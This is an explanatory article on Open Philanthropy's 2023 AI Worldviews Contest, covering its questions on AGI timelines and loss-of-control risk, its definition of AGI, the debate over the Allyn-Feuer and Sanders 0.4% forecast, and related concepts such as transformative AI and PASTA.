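# Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest: its two questions and its definition of AGI

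## What did the contest ask, and why?

In 2023, the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy ran the AI Worldviews Contest, which offered $225,000 in prizes for essays on two probabilities. The first was the probability that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by January 1, 2043. The organizers defined AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The second was the probability that, if AGI arrives by 2070, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe through loss of control over it. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals people did not intend, in ways people can no longer correct.

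### Why a grantmaker cared about these numbers

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and renamed itself Coefficient Giving (2025) in November 2025. Its staff recommend grants, but Tuna and Moskovitz make the final decisions about their own money. In 2022 the staff recommended more than $650 million, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. Up to then, about 70% of all funding had gone to global health and wellbeing, and the other 30% to "longtermist" areas, which aim to benefit humanity's long-run future and included AI risk.

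Seven years before the contest, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky made a case for AI grants that relied on a forecast. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more, defining the term as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky wrote that without this forecast, AI would probably still be a focus area, but a lower priority.

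Karnofsky argued in a companion essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that twenty years is a short time for a donor, because philanthropy often takes a long time to produce results, especially when it builds up a new field of research. If advanced AI arrives sooner, technical work done today is also more likely to apply to the systems that eventually matter.

The argument also depended on the size of the danger. Karnofsky reasoned in expected values, which weigh each outcome by its probability, and thought the stakes high enough to justify the grants even if there was only a 10% chance that the matter would become relevant within 20 years. He did not claim to know how likely an accidental global catastrophe was. His rough impression was that the overall likelihood was not high, but he had met very large differences of opinion and could imagine changing his mind within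 a year or so. He also worried that his advisers and the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources it has, formed an "echo chamber".

A large enough change in either probability could therefore move a lot of money. The question became more pressing in 2022, when the organization's available assets lost almost half their value and its leaders decided to revisit the split between the two portfolios.

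### The Future Fund's prize

Open Philanthropy's contest followed a similar one by the Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022, the Future Fund published its probabilities for three propositions and offered large sums to anyone who could persuade it to change them.

| Proposition | Stated position | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
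|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or a drastic loss of potential through loss of control of AGI, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | no such prize |

The 15% is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one event assuming that another occurs. All three figures were the personal credences (degrees of belief) of Nick Beckstead, who wrote the announcement and said he would consider them fair betting odds. They did not necessarily represent the whole team's views. Work that informed the fund without crossing a threshold could win smaller prizes, from $15,000 to $200,000. Beckstead thought it quite possible that the fund's whole focus on AI was misguided, and wrote that better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

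Open Philanthropy's staff would judge the entries. As a check on their decisions, the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc. would select a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting shorter-term events. The panel would review a subset of the entries and could recommend prizes for essays the staff had passed over.

FTX collapsed in November, before the Future Fund could complete its contest. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the fund's team resigned in an open letter on November 10. After FTX filed for bankruptcy, Beckstead added a note in a personal capacity saying that the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid.

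### The contest of 2023

Eleven days after the resignations, Open Philanthropy promised a replacement contest. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, said it would have the same spirit and purpose, but less money, different judges and different criteria for winning. Work first published on or after September 23, 2022 was eligible, so people could enter what they had written for the Future Fund. Submissions opened in March 2023 and closed on May 31.

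Open Philanthropy's first question was "What is the probability that AGI is developed by January 1, 2043?" The second asked, "Conditional on AGI being developed by 2070", how likely humanity was to "suffer an existential catastrophe due to loss of control over an AGI system". Each essay had to address only one of the questions. Neither question corresponded to the Future Fund's third proposition, on AGI by 2100.

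The thresholds disappeared too. Winning now depended on how far an essay informed a panel of staff, and it could do so in three ways:

- It could change a judge's central estimate of either probability.
- It could change the shape of a judge's probability distribution. A judge might still give AGI a 25% chance by 2043, say, but come to think that most of that chance falls in the next ten years, which would call for different grants.
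- It could clarify a concept or identify a crux, a point on which a disagreement turns, so that the judges could see what further research was worth doing.

An essay could therefore win without changing anyone's estimates, but the scoring favored essays that did. Considerations that changed a judge's beliefs about the date of AGI or its dangers counted for 67% of the score, and clarification of the underlying concepts for 33%. Under Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules*, judges scored each criterion from 0 to 10. One or two judges first screened out entries not made in good faith. Up to four then chose at least 24 finalists, and up to eight picked the winners.

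The judges stayed anonymous so that nobody could write for one person's known beliefs. They came from both the global health and longtermist teams. Open Philanthropy published only the range of their credences, which was about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and about 5% to 50% for catastrophe given AGI by 2070. The Future Fund would have paid half a million dollars at thresholds of 10% and 45% on the 2043 question, and its corresponding thresholds for catastrophe were 7% and 35%, a narrower range than the judges'. The judges shared an employer and a body of research, yet they already disagreed with each other by as much as the Future Fund had asked entrants to shift its opinion.

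### What the second question left open

On the day the contest opened, an entrant named David Johnston asked whether an existential catastrophe meant something like near-term extinction or could also be a future much worse than it might have been. Jason Schukraft replied in the comments on *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) that it was debatable whether a civilization that survives but fails to make good use of its "cosmic endowment", the resources of the wider universe, has suffered one. Entrants were free to keep to more recognizable cases such as extinction, unrecoverable collapse or dystopia.

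That permission left the definition of catastrophe unsettled. Someone who counts wasted potential as a catastrophe should give a higher probability than someone who counts only extinction and collapse, even if both expect the same future.

Johnston also asked about the words "an AGI system". They suggest one machine with one set of controls, but people might gradually lose control of a whole economy of interacting AGIs. Schukraft answered that a catastrophe in which humanity collectively loses control of an "ecosystem of AGIs" was also an acceptable topic.

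The contest set a deadline of 2070 for the arrival of AGI but none for the catastrophe. Another entrant, Mitchell Reynolds, pointed this out in April 2023 and proposed counting catastrophes up to the end of the century, guessing that the judges did not care about an AGI that goes wrong in 2500. The thread contains no reply. A later deadline can raise the probability of catastrophe but cannot lower it, so two entrants who agree about the risk may report different numbers if one stops at 2100 and the other sets no end date.

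The Future Fund had named two problems that advanced AI might bring: loss of control, and the concentration of power in the hands of whoever leads in the technology. Steven Cuppen, commenting on the pre-announcement, objected that the Future Fund's contest had focused on loss of control at the expense of concentration of power, and suggested a broader framing around catastrophes from AI in general. Open Philanthropy kept to loss of control, which excluded a large class of dangers. Someone could therefore give a low answer to its second question and still worry greatly about AI in the hands of a dictator.

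### Why the two answers cannot be multiplied

A reader who wants the overall risk may be tempted to multiply the two answers. With the Future Fund's figures, that gives 20% × 15% = 3%. But the 20% is the chance of AGI by 2043, and the 15% assumes AGI by 2070. The correct calculation uses the same date in both places:

P(AGI by 2070 and catastrophe) = P(AGI by 2070) × P(catastrophe, given AGI by 2070)

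Beckstead gave no probability for AGI by 2070, but it must lie between his 20% for AGI by 2043 and his 60% for AGI by 2100. Multiplying those figures by 15% puts the total risk from AGI developed by 2070 between 3% and 9%. The naive product, 3%, is correct only if AGI has no chance of arriving between 2043 and 2070.

Beckstead also described how his probability for AGI was spread over the years to 2100, which allows a closer estimate. He said the distribution was roughly a trapezoid, about twice as high at the start as at the end. If that probability declines in a straight line and totals 60% by 2100, about 20% falls before 2043, which matches his stated figure, and a little over 40% falls before 2070. The total risk is then about 6%, double the naive product.

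The 15% is an average over all the years in which AGI might arrive, and neither contest asked for a breakdown by arrival date. Greg Colbourn noted under the pre-announcement that the danger depends on how far research on AI safety and governance has come by the year AGI arrives. With the trapezoid's figures, the average would be 15% if the risk were 20% for AGI that arrives before 2043 and about 10% for AGI that arrives between 2043 and 2070.

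Readers cannot work out even the range for Open Philanthropy's own judges, because the organization published no credence for AGI by any date after 2043 and did not disclose whether the judges who expected AGI soonest were also the ones who feared it most.

### The dispute over the judges

Two days after the launch, the philosopher David Thorstad asked for a broader judging panel. He wrote that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in general hold strong and niche views about the future of AI, and that social scientists find that deliberation in like-minded, self-selected groups tends toward groupthink and extremism. A contest judged only by such a group would mostly confirm what its members already thought. Foundations that offer scientific prizes usually put at most one or two of their own people on the panel and fill the rest with outside experts.

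Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink and granted that staff might not recognize an excellent point made in an unfamiliar style. Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges but decided against them because it wanted to update its own thinking, and an outsider would find it harder to represent the staff's point of view. A commenter writing as Larks argued more bluntly that if a judge with quite different politics joined the panel, an essay might win with arguments that nobody at the organization found convincing, and the organization would gain nothing.

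Thorstad answered that arguments Open Philanthropy finds compelling are not the same as arguments that are compelling. This seems right, and Schukraft's reply does not fully address it. If the staff share a blind spot, their sense of having learned something is poor evidence that they have. Still, Open Philanthropy needed to know which arguments would change its grants, and only its staff could tell it that. The Future Fund's design had served both purposes, because its staff judged for themselves while superforecasters could reward what the staff had missed, but the 2023 contest had no such second panel.

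### The outcome

Open Philanthropy received 135 submissions. Schukraft (2023) named six winning entries at the end of September in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

| Winner | Essay | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | *AGI and the EMH* | $50,000 |
| Quintin Pope | *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* | $50,000 |
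| David Wheaton | *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* | $37,500 |
| Zach Freitas-Groff | *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* | $37,500 |
| Michael Cohen | *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* | $25,000 |
| Alex Bates | *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* | $25,000 |

Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to the organization's views on AI. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research.

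Ted Sanders, who had entered an essay, was surprised that five of the six winning essays were about risk and only one, *AGI and the EMH*, was about the date of AGI. "EMH" stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that market prices reflect what investors know. Sanders had expected three winners on each question, but when he reread the rules he found no guarantee of this in them.

According to the announcement, the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays and had sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. Schukraft could easily imagine another panel reasonably choosing other winners. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that readers could not tell which points the judges had found useful and which they had dismissed.

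When a commenter asked how much the contest had changed minds at Open Philanthropy, Schukraft replied that he would not read the winning entries "as collectively moving our views a ton". The winners were more skeptical of AI risk than the judges, which was unsurprising because the organization had sought the best challenges to its views. Thorstad had predicted a similarly small effect, but the effect would also have been small if the judges already knew the strongest objections and believed they had answered them. Another commenter asked whether any submission had informed a judge in one of the three listed ways, and got no answer in the thread.

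## What does the contest's definition of AGI require?

In a footnote to the first question, Open Philanthropy defined AGI as "something like" AI that "can quickly and affordably be trained" to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks", and to do them "at roughly human cost or less". The organizers conceded that AGI is hard to define precisely. Their real interest was the existential threat from advanced AI, so they also welcomed essays about related concepts such as human-level AI.

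That latitude helped essayists, but anyone who gives a probability has to decide what would count as AGI. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, applied the contest's definition literally and put the chance at 0.4%. The judges' own estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%.

### The definition, clause by clause

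Because the definition says "can be trained," a plain reading is that AGI exists once someone has a system that could learn nearly any job, even if it has learned only a few so far and hardly anyone uses it. Like a new employee, the system may need training before it can do a job.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read the clause more strictly, as requiring AI systems to be already working on a large scale by 2043. They inferred this from the contest's interest in existential risk. The hourly cost of AI labor matters if AI takes over ordinary work in bulk, but hardly matters if AI performs a single feat beyond human ability, such as designing a virus that wipes out humanity. They therefore concluded that the organizers had bulk work in mind. This is a reasonable guess about motives, but it adds a condition that is not in the footnote. Scale does matter indirectly, because if chips are scarce, buyers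 will bid up the hourly price of AI work, perhaps above a human wage.

The definition sets no time limit for "quickly" and no price for "affordably." People learn to operate an unfamiliar machine in hours but may take decades to master a profession, so the natural comparison for speed is with a human learning the same job. "Affordably" can conflict with the cost clause. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that training might still cost as much as $700 billion even after computing became 100,000 times cheaper. Spread over tens of billions of hours of work, that is about $10 an hour, which is below many human wages, but very few organizations could afford the initial cost.

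The definition doesn't specify what percentage counts as "nearly all" or what unit to measure it in, such as tasks or hours. A system might be able to do 95% of the tasks on a list of occupations, but those tasks might account for only 60% of the hours people work if the remaining ones are slow. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that even half of all valuable work would not be enough, which is surely right, but the threshold could be anywhere from perhaps 90% upward.

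The tasks must be "economically and strategically valuable". The word "strategically" adds work such as military planning, which has no ordinary market price. The footnote does not mention robots, but cooking, nursing and building all have economic value, so the definition, read literally, includes physical work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included it, and invited readers who disagreed to remove robots from the calculation.

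Whether an AI works at "human cost" depends on which workers it is compared with. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the ceiling at $25 an hour, which covers running the AI, a share of its training and a robot body if the job needs one. They meant this to be generous, since about 90% of workers worldwide earn less. They estimated that an AI would have to cost about $1 an hour to undercut the world's median worker. An AI that costs $20 an hour would therefore be cheaper than a lawyer but more expensive than most workers.

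### How AI in late 2026 measures up

AI in December 2026 does not meet the definition, because it falls short of "nearly all". Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The figure covers one company's use of existing systems, so it is better evidence about deployment than about what someone could train. Still, programming suits AI unusually well, because examples are plentiful and a computer can check much of the work. If AI usually needs help there, it is unlikely to manage nearly all other work alone.

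AI research is itself a strategically valuable task, and the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested models on it directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. It asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

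Both examples concern work at a computer. A reader who thinks the definition leaves out physical labor should therefore reach the same verdict.

AI already meets the cost clause for some tasks. When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders posted their paper for discussion in 2023, one commenter pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4 could write text for much less than $25 an hour. If a person still has to guide the AI, the price of its work should include that person's time. There is no price to compare for tasks that no AI can finish.

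"Quickly" and "affordably" are too vague to judge as worded. A forecaster would first have to choose a number of weeks and a number of dollars, and two forecasters who chose different numbers could disagree about whether the same system was AGI.

### How Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected "stunning advancements" in AI over the next 20 years. But they thought most of these would fall short of the contest's standard, and they listed achievements that would not count on their own:

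- self-driving vehicles that are safer than human drivers and automate all driving jobs
- robots that run warehouses and shops with nearly no people
- language models that read and write as well as humans and translate everything, including poetry, at an expert level
- AGI as intelligent as a human, which advises governments and writes well-cited scientific papers, but takes enormous computing resources to run
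- robots that can do most human labor but cost too much to replace low-paid workers

They then broke the arrival of AGI into ten steps, estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied:

P(AGI by 2043) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step 10, given steps 1 to 9)

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
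| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not delay it past 2043 | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI does not itself cause such a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.4% |
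| Economic depression does not | 95% | 0.4% |

The 60% for algorithms reflects a history of failed forecasts. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted that by 2022 the world was short of radiologists.

The 40% estimate for fast learning is based on how long it takes to gain experience. An AI chef that refines a recipe after each soufflé cannot bake a hundred in sequence any faster than a person can. If learning a profession took AI 20 or 30 years, as it does people, an AGI invented in the late 2030s would miss the deadline. Simulations, or many copies learning in parallel, might shorten the process, but the estimate reflects a judgment that success across nearly all jobs is less likely than not.

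The cost of running AGI lowers the overall probability more than any other step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ arithmetic operations per second. They chose a figure near the top of the published range partly because researchers had needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to reproduce one biological neuron's behavior. At 2023 prices, that much computation would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, so the cost had to fall by a factor of about 100,000. They expected better chips to cut it by a factor of 10 to 100. The rest of the reduction would have to come from AGI needing far less computation than a brain. They spread their probability evenly over ten possibilities for how much it would need, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain's computation or less to 100,000 times a brain's or more.

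The resulting 16% is sensitive to the exact ceiling. It excludes several combinations in their grid that come out at almost exactly $25 an hour, and counting them would raise it to about 26%. That is a large change for a difference of a few cents, given that the definition requires only "roughly" human cost.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked how many chips and how much power AI would need to do 10% of the world's work, a much lower standard than replacing nearly all workers. They put the chance of a severe war at 40%, mostly because China might invade Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips. They gave such a war a 75% chance of pushing AGI past the deadline, which leaves a 70% chance that war causes no such delay.

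They also ran the calculation for 2100, by which time they thought factories could expand and most wars or depressions would cause only a temporary setback. The result was 41%, so their pessimism about 2043 depends heavily on the deadline.

### Christiano's objections

In the comments, Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend), questioned both the numbers and the structure. He argued that the steps trade off against each other, so better-than-expected progress in one could make up for a shortfall in another. For example, more efficient algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed, and more capable AI could work with cruder robots.

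Christiano compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above its average. The answer is one half if each is equally likely to land above or below its own average. Someone who required all five to be above average would get ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 3%.

Sanders replied that the paper multiplies conditional probabilities, so each figure already allows for success in the earlier steps. For example, the paper assumes that factories would expand much faster in a world on its way to AGI. Christiano answered that this did not help, because the five quantities in his example are independent. Their conditional probabilities are therefore also one half, and the product is still wrong because the sum can be high without all five being high. He thought a war or a chip shortage would make AGI harder to build, and a forecaster should add up such difficulties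 instead of treating each as a separate requirement. Sanders pointed out that the 70% was already the chance that war does not delay AGI past 2043, and that the paper assumes most wars would not delay it that long.

The multiplication rule is sound when every step is necessary, but Christiano is right that it is hard to define ten necessary steps when the amount of each ingredient depends on the others. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders partly dealt with this by averaging over different computing requirements in the steps on cost and chips, but they did not do the same for robots, whose required quality depends on the AI that controls them. Sanders doubted that existing robot bodies could do most human jobs even with a human-level mind in control. As evidence, he noted that many people would gladly operate robots remotely for $1 an hour, but employers rarely hire them to do it.

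Christiano also disputed the estimate of the brain's computing power. Self-driving cars in 2023 ran on about 10¹⁴ operations per second. If driving occupies even 1% of the brain, the paper's figures imply that a driver uses at least 10¹⁸, or 10,000 times as much. The cars' failures would then be unsurprising, and would be little evidence of whether the algorithms were good enough. Sanders called this an "excellent argument" and said that perhaps they should update on it, though he resisted because the cars still handled unfamiliar places badly. He also said he could easily be persuaded to lower the brain estimate somewhat. Lowering it by a factor of 10 to 100, he said, would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%.

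Christiano and Sanders agreed that they disagreed most about how much AI would speed up its own development. Christiano expected automated research to bring AGI much closer by improving algorithms, chips and robots together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had already argued in the paper that steam engines made it cheaper to mine coal and build more steam engines, and that computers had long helped to design better computers, yet neither had caused a sudden leap. Sanders added in the discussion that if AI did half the work of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees, the company would have the equivalent of 800, which he did not consider revolutionary. The work AI still did badly and the supply of chips for experiments would then limit progress.

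Finally, Christiano suspected that some people gave low probabilities because they expected there to be *some* task AI could not do. He thought this had little bearing on AI's total impact. People cannot do some things that AI does easily, and nobody concludes that human economies must therefore grow slowly. AI that falls short on a few jobs could still transform the economy and then help close the remaining gaps.

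Christiano conceded that Open Philanthropy's question might be at fault. Sanders agreed that the definition mattered. He said he and his co-author would have given higher probabilities for AGI that was merely as smart as humans, or for AI that more than doubled world economic output.

### How much of the gap comes from the definition?

The ten probabilities allow a rough answer. Each row below omits the steps that a looser reading of the definition makes unnecessary and keeps Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' figures for the rest.

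| Reading of the definition | Steps dropped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At work on a large scale, physical jobs included | none | 0.4% |
| At work on a large scale, physical jobs excluded | robots | 0.7% |
| Ability only, physical jobs included | chips and power | 0.9% |
| Ability only, physical jobs excluded | both | 1.4% |
| The same, at any running cost | both, and cost | 9% |

These results are approximate. Training would still need some chips, which lowers them. But an easier target would probably be reached sooner, which raises them by leaving less time for wars or pandemics to interfere.

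Excluding both deployment and physical work multiplies the estimate by about 3.6, but the result is still only a seventh of the most skeptical judge's 10%. Dropping the cost clause closes most of the remaining gap, but the judges were using a definition that includes it. A judge could have ignored the clause only by reading the contest's phrase "something like" very loosely.

Changing the method has a larger effect, even with the strict definition. Another commenter objected that the paper counted surprises that might delay AGI but gave no separate weight to surprises that might bring it forward. He added three: an international race, a scientific breakthrough made by expensive early AGI, and an economic boom that greatly increases funding for the field. If each had a 5% chance of putting the world back on schedule, the total probability would rise from 0.4% to about 14%, which is within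 the judges' range. Even at 1% each, it would be about 3%. The commenter chose these figures for illustration, but Sanders agreed that it was "very reasonable" to include such scenarios.

Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the method and the assumptions about computing cost, and less of it from the definition. The 0.4% figure is too fragile to use as betting odds and is best read as a warning about how much the definition requires.

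Events since 2023 bear on two of the paper's assumptions. AI that writes most of Google DeepMind's code must run for far less than $250,000 an hour, or the company would not use it. This supports the low end of the paper's range for computing needs, though such AI still falls short of doing nearly all jobs. The poor results in Epoch AI's test fit the view that early systems will be uneven. They do not settle the dispute over automated research, because AI can speed up a laboratory while people still invent the methods.

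Sanders also plans to revisit his forecast in 2030 based on the progress of self-driving taxis. He will leave it alone if they are common across the United States but rare elsewhere, lower it if they still struggle with crowded parking lots, and raise it substantially if they can quickly learn the signs and rules of new places and spread rapidly across all countries.

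## How does the definition relate to "transformative AI" and to other definitions of AGI?

The contest defined AGI by what AI can do. Open Philanthropy's older term, "transformative AI", refers to what AI does to the world. In the 2016 post that introduced the term, Karnofsky defined it twice. The rough definition, with its comparison to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, leaves much to judgment, so he added a detailed one, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

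- **Science:** AI could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that later gets wide credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- **Jobs:** AI could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of its wages, unaided and at a cost similar to employing people.
- **AI-centered technology:** Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built on AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

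Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thought that AI meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too.

Karnofsky wanted "transformative AI" to be a less restrictive term than AGI, which Wikipedia then defined as a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. He thought AI might change the world with only a few abilities while lacking many others. For example, it might read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He wanted to include such systems because their risks and benefits could differ from those of more general AI. His 10% forecast for transformative AI also depended on including them, because he saw many paths to it, some of which did not require copying most of what human brains do, so the figure can't be used as a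 forecast of AGI.

### How large a transition?

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* (2019) that most people who encountered the rough definition of transformative AI misunderstood it. They tended to think of the "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually describes a much smaller change. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human wellbeing and power across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars, and larger than the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

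Muehlhauser added in a footnote that the full impact need not arrive by the forecast date, as long as AI has more or less "locked in" the change by then. This makes the date harder to identify, because people in the early years of a transition may not agree that it has become inevitable.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four published definitions of transformative AI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. One covered any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, a far lower bar than Karnofsky's. The paper proposed distinguishing three levels of change. AI might irreversibly alter one important area of life, as nuclear weapons altered war. It might spread through the whole economy, as electricity did. Or it might change civilization as deeply as farming and industry did. Only this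 third level fits Open Philanthropy's usage.

### Cotra, Davidson and PASTA

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released a forecast of transformative AI for comment in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), warning that its conclusions did not yet reflect the organization's institutional view. Cotra told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that software counted as transformative in the forecast if it made the economy grow ten times faster. An economy that doubles about every 25 years would then double every two and a half. Cotra assumed that people would use the software wherever it was profitable, so the definition concerns the growth AI would cause if nothing stopped its adoption.

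It is hard to tell from a growth rate what engineers would have to build, so Cotra imagined a "virtual human", a program that does the range of things a remote worker can do, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. Cotra thought such a program would be sufficient for transformative AI but not quite necessary, since a model with some superhuman skills and some gaps might also qualify.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, forecast AGI itself in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He defined it as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and cost no more than a human would. A single general system would qualify, as would a collection of narrower systems that together cover the tasks.

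The virtual human and Davidson's AGI resemble the contest's AGI, especially in comparing AI's cost with a person's. But both leave out physical work, which the contest's wording includes if read literally, and neither requires training to be quick and affordable, as the contest does. Open Philanthropy gave no source for the contest's wording, but it said the published work of Cotra, Davidson, Karnofsky and their colleague Joe Carlsmith broadly represented the judges' views.

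In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky introduced PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is any system, or collection of systems, that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He wanted to avoid some of the "baggage" of debates over AGI, and thought that something narrower would be enough to make this century the most important in history.

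His argument depends on a feedback loop. Computers already help with research, but people still have to do part of the work, and the number of people grows slowly. PASTA would remove that limit. If it could also find cheaper ways to build and run more copies of itself, the copies would produce more ideas, including ideas for making still more copies. A system that automated only 90% of research would speed up research, but the number of people would still limit its pace.

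Cotra later moved to an even narrower target. In 2020 Cotra had pictured a model that could do almost all remote work, but Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, thought automating most of the tasks in AI research would be enough. If researchers would otherwise need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI that made their field move ten times faster would let them do it in one. Cotra listed this lower bar first among the reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner, which were ordered roughly by importance.

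One commenter objected that recent gains on two prominent tests had come mostly from simple methods and enormous amounts of computation. If computing power limits research more than labor does, replacing the researchers will not make research ten times faster. This is a serious objection to the lower bar, but a weaker one to the virtual human, who could also help design and finance more chips.

By 2023 Open Philanthropy was using the terms loosely. Entrants could write about related concepts, including transformative AI and PASTA. When naming the winners, Schukraft described the contest's goal as learning about the timeline to transformative AI and its risks. The older term, "transformative AI", remained in use after the contest. *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (Rosenfeld, 2026) is by a deputy director at Coefficient Giving, whose fund for this area is called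 "Navigating Transformative AI".

### Does AGI imply transformative AI, or the reverse?

AGI as the contest defines it appears to satisfy Karnofsky's jobs criterion, because AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost can presumably do more than half of them.

This is less certain if the contest's definition leaves out physical work. Much of the world's workforce in 2016 farmed, built, cooked or carried things, so AI confined to a computer might not cover most jobs. It would be more likely to meet the alternative test, which is to cover work that earns over half of all wages, because office work tends to pay more.

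Karnofsky's jobs criterion also has a fixed baseline, 2016, which the contest's definition lacks. If AI takes over a task, the price of that task falls and people move to work that AI does badly. A judge in 2043 who considered only the tasks valuable in 2043 might find that AI still fell short of doing nearly all of them, even if it could do everything people did for a living in 2016.

AI could meet the jobs criterion without causing a transition. A government might forbid its use, its developer might keep it secret, or there might be too few chips to run it widely. In any of these cases, the AI would be AGI in the contest's sense and would meet Karnofsky's detailed definition, but not his rough one. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* likewise treats deployment as a separate condition, since it considers whether growth might rise about tenfold once advanced AI is in wide use.

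It is clearer that transformative AI need not be AGI. AI that excelled at science but could not teach a class or run a restaurant would not be AGI, but it might still bring about a transition by inventing a source of very cheap energy.

A forecaster who has a probability for AGI therefore needs two more numbers to get one for a transition:

P(transition) = P(AGI) × P(transition, given AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(transition, given no AGI)

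Transformative AI in the rough sense can be more or less likely than AGI by a given date. The Future Fund put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20%. If, for illustration, AGI would cause a transition by that date 80% of the time, and the chance of a transition if AGI isn't developed by then is 10%, the total chance of a transition is 16% + 8% = 24%, slightly more than the chance of AGI. If slow deployment reduces the 80% to 40%, and narrower AI has only a 5% chance of causing a transition without AGI, the total is 8% + 4% = 12%. Transformative AI in the detailed sense should be at least as likely as AGI, because AGI would already count.

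### The Future Fund's AGI

The Future Fund also used the word AGI, but defined it by its effects. Its announcement described a world in which, for any job a human can do, some program can do it for $25 an hour or less, and whole companies consist of AI managers and AI workers. For the purposes of the prize, AGI would exist once AI systems powered a transformation as profound as the one in that world.

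The AI systems did not have to replace every worker. Beckstead thought PASTA would probably count, depending on its actual effects. He also warned entrants against relying on a single measure such as world output, which might stop being informative if events became strange enough.

Human extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential counted automatically if AI caused it. This changes the calculation for the question about risk. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. In 20 of them, someone builds AGI in the contest's sense by 2070, and in three of those 20, loss of control leads to catastrophe. In two of the other 80, people lose control of a narrower system, perhaps one that only does biology, and it wipes out humanity before anyone builds AGI.

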